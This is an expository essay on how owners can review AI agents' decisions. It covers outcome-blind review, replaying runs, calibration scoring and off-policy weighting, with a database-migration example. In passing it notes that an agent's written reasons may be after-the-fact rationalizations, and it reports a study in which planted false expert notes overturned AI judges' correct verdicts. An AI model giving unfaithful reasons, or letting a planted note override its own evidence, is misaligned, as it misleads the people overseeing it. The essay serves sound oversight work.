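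All these results are averages over many runs. If a model mentions an influence 25% of the time, a reviewer can't tell whether the record of Saturday's migration is faithful. The owner can get better evidence by rerunning that decision with one fact changed, if it can still be replayed. But this shows only what tends to influence the model in that situation, and the original run may have been an exception.

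A record can therefore be early and complete and still be a rationalization. The gatekeeper can prove that the agent wrote its reasons before the migration, and a reviewer can confirm from the logs that it read every document it listed, but the agent may have settled on testing first and then found an argument for it. It may also have chosen the 5% to support that argument, so the reviewer should compare the figure with the two failures in 40. If the figure is consistent with that failure rate, the reviewer can still conclude that testing was the better choice, because that depends on the options, probabilities and costs, not on why the agent chose it. But the reviewer can't assume that the agent will choose as well next time, because an agent that tests out of habit will also spend $400 on a test when a failure would cost only $300.

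## Reviewing a single decision

Even with an early and complete record, the safest way to judge a decision is outcome-blind review, in which the reviewer reaches a verdict from the record before learning how the decision turned out. Knowing the outcome can bias the verdict. Baron and Hershey found that raters marked a choice down after bad luck even when they knew the odds.

### The order of reading

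The review has four steps:

1. A colleague or a program prepares a file. It contains the decision record, a snapshot of the information the agent could get at the time, and the commands the agent then ran, with their results removed.
2. The reviewer answers five questions. Did the agent look for enough information? Did it see the real options? Did the evidence support its probabilities? Did it choose well, given those probabilities? Did it carry out what it chose?
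3. The reviewer writes a verdict with a reason for each answer, and sends a hash of the text to someone else.
4. The reviewer opens the outcome. If it exposes a false entry in the record, the reviewer writes a second verdict and keeps the first.

The snapshot has to stop at the moment of decision. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of AI systems that make clinical decisions as a patient's case develops, labels a decision "hindsight reliance" if it explicitly draws on evidence from later in the patient's record. The paper treats its count of these decisions as a minimum, since a system can use later evidence without mentioning it. A reviewer with a full trace can do the same, so it is better to cut the trace at 14:10 than to ask the reviewer to ignore the rest. The paper has a separate label for relying on a result that existed but had not yet been released. In the migration,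 the equivalent would be a fault report that another team wrote on Friday but did not share, and the snapshot should leave it out.

More information was worth getting if it could have changed the choice and would have saved more, on average, than it cost. Reading the log of 40 earlier migrations takes a minute and can change a choice that makes a $500 difference. Waiting for the database administrator wasn't justified, because no reply was likely before Monday and missing the weekend window costs $1,500 for another week on the old system. Testing first brings the expected loss down to $500, so the administrator's answer could have saved at most $500 on average.

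To check the probabilities, the reviewer should write down an estimate from the snapshot before looking at the agent's figure, which might otherwise bias the estimate. The reviewer can answer the last question from the commands without their results. The commands show, for example, whether the agent migrated with the same script it had tested.

Hiding the outcome doesn't work if the company reviews only failures, because reviewers can guess the outcome from being asked to review the decision. The company has to include decisions that succeeded. These deserve review anyway, since 95 in 100 skipped tests in the migration example end well, and reviewing only failures would miss them.

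### Three migrations

Suppose three agents face the same migration. Each has read the log, in which 2 of 40 similar migrations failed, and each has listed testing before migrating as an option. A test costs $400 and leaves a 0.5% chance of a $20,000 failure.

| | Skipped the test, stating a 5% risk | Tested first | Skipped the test, stating a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
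| Real options? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilities supported? | Yes | Yes | No, the log suggests 5% |
| Good choice on its own figures? | No, $1,000 against $500 | Yes, $500 against $1,000 | Yes, $200 against $500 |
| Carried out as chosen? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Error of choice | Sound | Error of belief |
| Outcome, opened last | Success | Failure | Failure |

The agent that stated a 5% risk gave only one reason for skipping the test, that it would take five hours. There was time to run it before the window closed. Skipping the test would have been right if those hours had been worth more than $500 to the company, but the record contains no such figure. The reviewer therefore writes that the choice cost the company $500 on average, and keeps this verdict after learning that the migration went perfectly.

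The agent that tested first found no faults, migrated, and corrupted 200 addresses. Its choice was still the better one, even if the reviewer now doubts that a test catches nine faults in ten. If a test catches only half of them, the risk after testing is 2.5%, and testing has an expected loss of

$400 + 0.025 × $20,000 = $900

which is still below the $1,000 for migrating at once.

The agent that wrote "99% chance of success" also lost customer records. By its own figures, skipping the test had the lower expected loss, although the decision looks reckless given the log. At the supported 5% risk, testing had the lower expected loss, so the same comparison would have led the agent to test. It compared the options correctly but was wrong about the risk. The agent that stated 5% had the right number and skipped the test anyway. Both agents took the same action with the same expected loss, but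 the first should improve its risk estimates, while the second should use its estimates when choosing what to do.

The verdict on the 99% estimate depends on what else is in the file. If the agent had never opened the log, the reviewer would also fault its search for evidence. Mismatched data types caused both earlier failures, so if the agent had checked this database and found none, 99% might have been a reasonable estimate. The verdict would then be "sound", despite the lost records.

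### One failure against a stated 95%

An agent that gives a 95% chance of success expects to fail once in 20 times, so one failure is weak evidence that the number was wrong. Suppose the reviewer was 90% sure that the risk of failure was 5%, as stated, and thought there was a 10% chance that it was really twice as high. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(risk was 10% | failure) = (0.1 × 0.10) / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 18%

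The reviewer should still be 82% sure of the agent's figure. Adding the new failure to the log makes the failure rate 3 in 41, or 7.3%. Testing first is still the right choice at that rate.

A failure is much stronger evidence against a stated 99% than against a stated 95%. If a reviewer had been 90% sure that the risk was 1%, and had given a 10% chance that it was really 10%, one failure would raise that 10% chance to 53%. Even then, the log is better evidence than the failure. It shows that the 99% was unsupported, and a reviewer could have written that on Saturday afternoon. Checking a stated 95% against results takes many records, because even when 20 decisions each have a true 95% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails.

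### Professional reviewers

Experts judging work in their own field are also swayed by outcomes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases where anesthesia had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

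Every reviewer in that experiment knew of some injury, so it can't show what a reviewer who didn't know the outcome would have written. For *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent four written cases to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly in emergency medicine, and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly or had no ending. The cases were designed to range from excellent to poor care. For three of them, the table shows the share of physicians who called the care adequate.

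| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal case, a bad outcome lowered the rating by 40 points, while a good one raised it by only 4. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, the good outcome seems to have had more influence, though the confidence intervals for 8% and 24% overlap slightly. This fits the migration example, where a good outcome can make a poor decision look better. In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference.

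The physicians also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been in each case. For the abdominal pain case, they put the chance at 15% when they weren't told the outcome and 32% when they were told it was bad. Years of experience didn't affect the quality ratings, so choosing senior reviewers is probably no substitute for hiding the outcome. The participants were volunteers reading short cases online, and a reviewer with a whole file may do better.

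AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, also recommends withholding the patient's outcome when reviewing diagnostic mistakes and having an independent panel assess the process in a structured way. Independence alone isn't enough, since Brownback and Kuhn's third-party judges were biased too.

### Readers who know the outcome

Courts, insurers and customers usually read a record because something went wrong, so they already know the outcome was bad. Research on auditors suggests that a fuller record can then hurt the people who wrote it. Backof (2015), in *The Impact of Audit Evidence Documentation on Jurors' Negligence Verdicts and Damage Awards*, reports that jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when their workpapers (the files documenting their work) showed that they had considered alternative accounting treatments. This evidence made the error look foreseeable.

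An AI agent's list of options has the same problem. A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome needs the list to see whether the agent thought of testing. But "considered testing, migrated at once" looks like proof that the agent foresaw the failure to someone who knows that the data was lost.

Backof also found that jurors who read about the alternatives awarded lower damages if the workpapers linked each audit risk to the work the auditors did to address it, because the jurors saw the auditors' earlier work as closer to the standards. An agent can make the same link in its reasons field by writing what it did about each risk, such as "mismatched data types: tested on a copy, no faults found". The benefit is limited, since the finding concerns the size of the award and not the verdict of negligence.

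Leaving the alternatives out is also risky. *The impact of requiring audit documentation on judgments of audit quality* examined AS3, a US standard that requires auditors to document more of their work, partly to reduce their exposure to lawsuits. Law students, standing in for legal professionals, judged an audit that had failed. When the rules didn't require auditors to document how they followed up inconsistent evidence, following it up improved the students' view of the audit, and documenting that work had no significant further effect. When documentation was required, the work helped only if the auditors had documented it. An owner who makes the options field compulsory should therefore expect readers to treat an empty field as a sign that the agent considered no alternatives.

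Telling people who judge a decision not to second-guess it has mixed results. Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020), in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability*, tested an "auditor judgment rule", which forbids jurors to second-guess a judgment that an auditor made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The rule made jurors less likely to hold the audit firm culpable for missing a fraud, as did training them in the legal concept of negligence. But the relatively few jurors who still found against the firm set higher damages than jurors who found against it without the rule or the training. The researchers had predicted this as a reaction against being constrained, but these jurors may have been harsher to begin with.

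Given these findings, the first person to judge the record should be someone who doesn't know the outcome. Managers, lawyers and customers should then receive the record with that person's dated verdict. The audit experiments tested other remedies, so it is unclear how much a blind verdict would influence a juror. A favorable one would at least be evidence that the decision looked sound to someone without hindsight.

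### AI reviewers

An owner with thousands of records will probably want an AI model to review most of them. A model's review isn't blind if the outcome is in its input, and the evidence so far suggests that knowing the outcome sways models at least as much as it sways people. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two studies of this. In 2024, Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. The models, such as GPT-4, had estimated the probability of harm before learning the outcome and could still see their estimates when they judged again. In 2026, Misaki Matsuura and colleagues found that models' clinical judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline. The models in the 2024 study are several generations old, but the newer clinical result gives little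 reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

A model that can check the facts itself may still defer to someone else's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that could read an agent's full trace, run code and query databases. They had each judge assess a run without any hint, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts across four models and five sets of tasks.

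In a database migration task, the judge without the note confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the run 0.99. With a note saying that the agent had left requirements unmet, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert, scored the run 0.70 and failed it. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. More checking didn't help these two models, which changed their verdicts more often on the runs they investigated longest.

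The notes in this experiment were false, while an incident report of a failed migration is usually true. But a judge that defers to a false note may well defer to a true one, and even a true report of failure is poor evidence about the quality of the decision. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes reporting failure led judges to overturn more correct verdicts than notes reporting success did. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run changed about one correct verdict in ten.

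Warnings help only partly. Brown and colleagues added a line telling one judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement lowered harmful reversals only to 16%. For reviewing decisions, it is simpler to keep the outcome out of everything the judge reads, including the file name and the incident ticket's title. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that a judge's earlier score can also remain in its input as a label or tag. The model that writes the blind verdict should therefore start in a new session, and a separate session should compare the verdict with the outcome.

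An AI reviewer may also find faults that aren't there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked AI judges to mark the first mistake in a coding agent's run, or say there was none. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A successful run can contain a real mistake, but a person and another model, both working from pages that hid the outcome, marked at most one of the same ten. A company that uses an AI reviewer should include some decisions it knows were sound, to see how often the reviewer objects to them.

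### Running the decision again

If the owner has saved the state of the agent and its surroundings, a reviewer can restart the agent just before the decision, many times over:

1. Restore the files, the database and the agent's messages to how they were at 14:10.
2. Let the agent continue with fresh randomness, and count how often it skips the test.
3. Restart it again with "migrate at once" as its next action, let it finish, and count the failures. Do the same for "test first".

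Step 2 shows whether the choice was typical. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) samples 12 continuations from the same point in a run. If all 12 skipped the test, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the agent skips it at least 78% of the time in that situation. If only 2 did, the original choice was atypical.

Step 3 estimates how good each option was. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replace one action in a failed run and let the same agent continue five times. As a control, they also let it continue five times from its original action. They measure the replacement's benefit as the difference between the two success rates. Without the control, a reviewer might credit the new action with a success that the agent would have had on any second attempt. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that one continuation from each action doesn't establish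 what an action contributed.

Re-running can also show how much of a result was luck. Canale and Soulis replayed 143 recorded runs in a simulated back office where the same action always has the same effect. They kept a failure if at most 20% of its replays succeeded, and a success if at least 80% did. That left 103 runs. The other 40 didn't have stable results, although only the agent's own behavior could vary.

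One could argue that re-running the agent makes decision records unnecessary. A record contains the agent's guess about the risk, which is often overconfident, and its stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. Re-running measures the failure rate and shows what the agent tends to do, whatever it writes. It also doesn't rely on anyone's reading of the trace. Shen and colleagues estimated the agent's chance of success just before and just after each step that a judge had called the first mistake, and for 66% of these labels the chance didn't drop. Readers of a trace are evidently poor at finding where a run went wrong, and re-running can correct them.

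The argument is strong for coding tasks in a sealed test environment, but it has several limits, the first of which is that the original state can be hard to restore. Shen and colleagues repeated every recorded command and compared the output with the log, and could rebuild only 74% of one agent's runs, even though these were software tasks in isolated containers. Many tools don't report such a check. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that two earlier replay methods gave no measure of how closely a restored run matched the live one. A live customer database is even harder to restore, because new orders keep arriving and the old system may soon be gone.

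Re-running a decision is also harder when it involved other people. If the agent had asked the administrator for advice, the administrator would need to answer again without knowing what happened. A simulated administrator could reply, but the result would then depend on how accurately the simulation reproduced the real administrator's advice. If the provider has withdrawn the model version that made the decision, a re-run tests its successor instead.

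Estimating the risk of a rare failure takes a very large number of runs. Shen and colleagues begin with eight continuations at each point, which is reasonable when an agent fails about half the time. If the risk is 5%, eight runs would show no failures 66% of the time. Even 100 runs with 5 failures give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, which is barely enough to tell whether the risk is above 2.2%, the level at which testing becomes worthwhile. To show that the risk after a test is below 0.5%, the reviewer would need about 600 runs without a failure.

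The amount of computing needed depends on how many decisions the reviewer examines. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations to trace the chance of success through one failed run. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which concerns agents that repair computer networks, estimates that scoring every action in 30 runs would take 114,520 restarts and about 6,000 hours on graphics processors. Checking one important decision takes much less. But in a smaller trial with four restarts per state, all 19 of the clearly harmful actions scored zero, mostly because the outcome was nearly settled before the agent took them. A bad decision can therefore look harmless if the run was going to fail anyway.

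The most basic limit is that re-running may measure something other than the risk the agent faced. Both failures in the migration log came from mismatched data types. If this database has the same fault, nearly every re-run of "migrate at once" will fail; otherwise, almost none will. The measured risk will therefore be close to either 100% or zero, whereas the agent could reasonably have estimated 5% at 14:10, when it didn't know whether the database had the fault. A reviewer who judged the agent by the measured figure would be using information that the agent could have obtained only by running the $400 test.

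Re-running can still show what the agent tends to choose and how reliably it carries out a plan, but not what it believed during the original run. Shen and colleagues found that the largest drop in the chance of success usually came early, in most runs at or before the agent's first edit. In 81% of the steps where this drop happened, the agent was only reading. Their close examination of four runs suggests that the agent had typically adopted a wrong diagnosis at that point. Restarts can locate such a step, but the reviewer needs the agent's own account to learn what it concluded there.

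## Scoring many decisions together

Several hundred records can confirm a stated 5% risk, which a single migration can't do. Over many decisions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, while a misjudged probability pushes the results in the same direction every time.

### How luck averages out

Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The gap between what happened and what the agent forecast then has two parts:

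outcome − stated risk = (outcome − true risk) + (true risk − stated risk)

The first bracket measures luck and the second measures misjudgment. The true risk is the share of failures among all migrations that would have looked the same to the agent when it chose. If one database has a fault the agent couldn't see, that counts as bad luck.

Suppose the agent states a 5% risk of failure when the true risk is 8%. If the migration fails, the gap between the outcome (1) and the stated risk is 0.95, of which 0.92 is luck and 0.03 is misjudgment. If it succeeds, the outcome is 0 and the gap is −0.05, of which −0.08 is luck and 0.03 is again misjudgment. The misjudgment is very hard to detect in one migration. Over n independent migrations, its average stays at 3 percentage points, while the average luck shrinks toward zero, with a standard deviation (its typical size) of √(0.08 × 0.92 / n). *Adding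 Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same square-root rule for the uncertainty in AI models' test scores.

| Migrations | Typical luck in the average | Misjudgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3 points |
| 400 | 1.4 points | 3 points |
| 2,500 | 0.5 points | 3 points |

At $20,000 per failure, those 3 points come to $600 per migration. Halving the luck takes four times as many decisions.

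### Testing a stated 95%

Suppose an agent gives each of 400 migrations a 95% chance of success. If that figure is right, the expected number of failures is 400 × 0.05 = 20, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4

About 96% of the time, such an agent would have between 12 and 29 failures. Thirty-five failures would be 3.4 standard deviations above the expected number, and luck alone would produce that many or more in about one of every 900 such sets. The owner can reasonably conclude that the 95% estimate was too high. The observed failure rate is 8.75%, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 6.4% to 11.9%.

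Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an agent with a true risk of 8% would still have 29 or fewer failures about a third of the time. The owner should also choose the set of decisions before looking at the results, because running the test only after a bad month selects for bad luck.

Fewer failures than the agent predicted are also a problem, since an agent that exaggerates risks will run tests it doesn't need. Most of the agents in the studies described earlier were overconfident, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that five coding agents built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were underconfident. An owner therefore can't assume whether to raise or lower an agent's risk estimates.

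### Rare harms

Rare failures take far more decisions to measure than common ones. The table shows how many decisions an owner needs to detect that the true risk is twice the stated risk, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the error. The figures use the normal approximation, which treats the count of failures as if it followed a bell curve.

| Stated risk | True risk | Decisions needed |
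|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 150 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 1,600 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | about 16,000 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic when failures are few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. This test has 1,600 decisions, but they should produce only 8 failures if the stated 0.5% is right. An exact calculation shows that the owner would have to see at least 14 failures before raising an alarm, and an agent with a true risk of 1% would reach 14 only 73% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes about 1,800 decisions.

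Few companies will run that many migrations. They can learn faster by scoring a more common event that leads to the harm. If a test on a copy catches nine faults in ten, an agent that expects a 0.5% risk after testing should expect the test to find a fault 4.5% of the time. If faults are really twice as common as the agent expects, the owner needs only about 170 tests to detect it. Those tests don't check whether the test really catches nine faults in ten.

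Averages can also hide rare harms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise score well.

### Failures with a shared cause

These sample sizes assume that the outcomes are independent. If an agent runs ten migrations a night over the same network, one outage can make all ten fail. A standard correction from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) discusses for tests of language models, is Leslie Kish's design effect:

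design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of decisions in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative.

For 400 migrations run 10 a night over 40 nights, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes on the same night, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the 400 give about as much information as 143 independent migrations. The standard deviation of the number of failures rises from 4.4 to 7.3. The 35 failures are then 2.1 standard deviations above the expected 20, which is suspicious but could well be luck. With a correlation of 1, the 400 migrations would give only as much information as 40 independent ones.

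Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that allowing for shared passages made the standard error about three times larger, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. *GYROval* also notes that the usual correction tends to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups, so the corrected error for the 40 nights in this example may still be too small.

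An owner who knows about an outage can exclude the migrations it affected. Suppose 10 of the 35 failures happened on one night when the network went down. The other 390 migrations had 25 failures against an expected 19.5, which is only 1.3 standard deviations too many. But excluding that night is fair only if the agent's 5% wasn't supposed to cover outages. The owner also needs a rule for exclusions that doesn't depend on the results, because otherwise they could find a reason to excuse any failure.

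### The Brier score

A calibration test compares the total number of failures with the forecast, so an agent can pass it without knowing which migrations are risky. The Brier score also depends on how well the agent distinguishes risky migrations from safe ones. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A stated 5% risk scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if the migration succeeds and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it fails. The owner averages these scores, and a lower average is better.

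According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". His score has this property because an agent that states a risk q when the true risk is p can expect to score

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term depends only on the true risk, so the agent's forecast can't change it. The squared term is zero only when the agent states the true risk. Every other forecast therefore has a worse expected score, which makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't a proper scoring rule. If the true risk is 5%, an agent that honestly says 5% has an average difference of 0.095, but one that always says 0% has a lower average of 0.05.

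A proper rule can still give little weight to an error that matters. If the true risk is 5%, stating 1% raises the expected Brier score only from 0.0475 to 0.0491, or about 3%. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The same error raises its expected value by about 21%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. The owner therefore has to choose a rule that suits the decision.

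A score in dollars may be the best choice for an agent that acts on its forecasts. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes how to build one. The owner works out which action would be best if the stated probability were true, then scores the forecast by what that action earns or loses. With a $400 test that leaves a 0.5% risk, migrating at once is the best action for any stated risk below 2.5%. If the true risk is 5%, a forecast of 1% costs $500 more on average than a forecast of 5%, while a forecast of 4% costs nothing extra because it also leads to running the test.

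### Splitting the score

The average Brier score can be split into three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f × (1 − f), where f is the overall failure rate. To find the other two terms, the owner groups the decisions by stated risk. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's failure rate and f. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated risk and its failure rate. Both averages are weighted by group size.

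Suppose the 400 migrations with 35 failures consist of 200 migrations of simple databases, with 5 failures (2.5%), and 200 of complex ones, with 30 failures (15%). The table shows the scores of three sets of forecasts for these migrations.

| Stated risk, simple and complex | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.0798 | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0813 |
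| 2% and 8% | 0.0798 | 0.0039 | 0.0025 | 0.0784 |
| 2.5% and 15% | 0.0798 | 0.0039 | 0 | 0.0759 |

In the second row, for example, discrimination is the average of (2.5% − 8.75%)² and (15% − 8.75%)², which is 0.0039. Those forecasts are less well calibrated than a flat 5%, but they have a better Brier score because they separate risky databases from safe ones. The last row shows the best result recalibration could achieve, because the recalibration uses the same failures it is scored on.

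Most of each score is uncertainty, which depends on the tasks, not the agent. An agent that handles only easy migrations will have a low Brier score even if its forecasts are useless. A comparison of two agents should therefore use their forecasts of the same decisions. An agent rewarded for a low score may also try to avoid hard tasks.

Looking at calibration alone can lead to bad choices. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reexamined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that an earlier paper had praised for its low calibration error. On a set of images in 100 categories, the method cut miscalibration by more than 90%, averaged over seven models. But it also cut discrimination by about 80%, and the share of images classified correctly fell from 78% to 48%. Methods that largely preserved the order of the probabilities avoided this loss.

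### Options the agent didn't choose

The owner sees the outcome of only the option the agent chose. If an agent always tests a migration first, the owner can't learn from any number of records whether its 5% estimate of the chance of failure without a test was right. The forecasts the owner can check are also a biased sample. Even if an agent underestimates the risk as often as it overestimates it, it will tend to skip the test when its estimate is too low, so the migrations it runs without testing will fail more often than it forecast.

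Comparing the options' average results can still mislead, because agents choose different options in different cases. Suppose migrating at once has a 1% risk of failure for each of 1,000 simple databases and a 9% risk for each of 1,000 complex ones. The agent migrates 90% of the simple ones at once, but only 10% of the complex ones. The expected result is 9 failures among 900 simple databases and 9 among 100 complex ones, an overall failure rate of 1.8%. Migrating at once looks safe only because the agent mostly did it with simple databases.

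Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a remedy for systems that choose partly at random. For every decision, the system logs the situation, the action, the result, and the probability with which it picked that action. This probability concerns the choice, unlike the 5%, which concerns the outcome. Inverse propensity weighting then divides each result by the probability of the choice, so that a case with a 10% chance of being migrated at once stands for ten like it:

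estimated failures if all 2,000 were migrated at once = 9 / 0.9 + 9 / 0.1 = 100

That gives the correct failure rate of 5%. The same calculation works for losses. If a test again costs $400 and catches nine faults in ten, the simple averages put the options in the wrong order:

| | Migrate at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss where the agent chose it | $360 | $564 |
| Weighted estimate for all 2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

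The method gives unreliable estimates when the agent almost never chooses an option. Suppose it migrates only 1 in 1,000 complex databases at once. About 91% of the time, the owner will see no failures among those migrations and estimate an overall failure rate of about 0.5%. Otherwise there will usually be one failure, which counts as 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 50%. The estimates are still right on average, but no single one is useful. If the agent never chooses the option, the estimate leaves out the failures that option would cause, however much data the owner collects.

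Choosing at random more often improves the estimates, but the agent then sometimes takes an option it expects to be worse. For a complex database, the expected loss is $1,800 when migrating at once and $580 when testing first, so each random choice to migrate at once costs an extra $1,220 on average. The stakes were smaller in Agarwal and colleagues' applications, such as picking a news article or deciding how many minutes to wait before rebooting an unresponsive machine. The quality of the estimates also depends on which options the data cover. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) reports a simulation in which 1,000 observations concentrated on promising options were as informative as 100,000 spread evenly over 10,000 options.

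Language models pose another difficulty, because their actions are long texts and any particular text is very unlikely. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to rank five versions of a chatbot from logged answers. A standard form of weighting ordered pairs correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 94% when they generated new answers and had a calibrated AI judge score them. They suggest that weighting may still work for choices among tools. The problem gets worse over a whole task, because the weights multiply from step to step. If a new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged actions, that run gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, call the method impractical for agents that take many steps.

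A decision record makes weighting more feasible by reducing the choice to a few named options. The software can then pick among the acceptable options with known probabilities and log those probabilities. An agent's own statement of how likely it was to pick an option would be a poor substitute for the logged probabilities.

### Intelligence analysts and grant makers

Some organizations already score their staff's recorded forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from about six years of an intelligence unit's reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts on each subject determined what had happened. In 94% of cases, the forecast gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50%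 to one that didn't.

The analysts were underconfident, so Mandel and Barnes moved the analysts' probabilities further from 50%, turning 75% into 90%, for example. A version of this correction cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, though they fitted it to the same forecasts they tested it on. Their follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and also found them good but underconfident.

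*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed forecasts by staff at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants, such as whether a recipient would hire analysts within three months of receiving the money. Of the 1,345 predictions that were ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

| | Intelligence analysts | Open Philanthropy |
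|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | 1,514 | 743 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Discrimination | 0.182 | 0.037 |
| Miscalibration | 0.016 | about 0.004 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.217 |

The grant maker's miscalibration figure is approximate because it is what remains after accounting for the other terms. By this measure, its staff were better calibrated than the analysts but much worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Prieto reports that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and cites a colleague's view that discrimination takes research while calibration may need only reflection. The staff's questions may also have been harder than the analysts'.

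Pooling the forecasts revealed a pattern that most of the separate groups were too small to show. In the discussion of the review, Prieto fitted a line to Open Philanthropy's calibration curve. The 95% confidence interval for its slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, so this suggests mild overconfidence overall. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar tendency. Among its 198 resolved forecasts, unlikely events happened somewhat more often than staff expected and likely events somewhat less often.

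All three organizations had trouble judging outcomes. About a fifth of the analysts' numerical forecasts described events too vaguely for a clear verdict, and counting those as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. GiveWell forecast the results of its own future analyses but sometimes hadn't done them by the deadline. An agent's record can avoid much of this trouble by naming a test and a date, as the complete migration record does.

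These reviews provide little evidence about the very high probabilities that matter most for a migration. The analysts' scale had no step between 90% and 100%, and only eight of Open Philanthropy's scored predictions were above 90%. Slightly more than half of those eight came true.

### When outcomes are enough

If luck averages out, an owner with enough decisions may not need records. Suppose one agent always migrates at once and another always tests first, on similar databases. If their average losses differ by $500, about 660 migrations by each agent would usually be enough to detect the difference. The owner could then keep the agent with the lower average loss without knowing what either one expected. Outcomes can also expose a mistake that the agent and its reviewers share, such as a type of fault that none of them thought of. A stated probability therefore adds little to the choice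 between two agents when decisions are frequent and similar, results come quickly, and there are no rare disasters.

Most agents' work is more varied. Suppose an agent takes 400 different actions, including migrations, refunds and server restarts, and 40 of them fail. That number means nothing without some idea of how many should have failed. If the agent gave a 1% risk to 200 of the actions, 5% to 100 and 20% to the other 100, the expected number of failures is

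200 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.20 = 27

with a standard deviation of 4.8. Forty failures are 2.7 standard deviations too many, so the agent probably understated its risks. The owner can reach this conclusion even if no two actions were alike.

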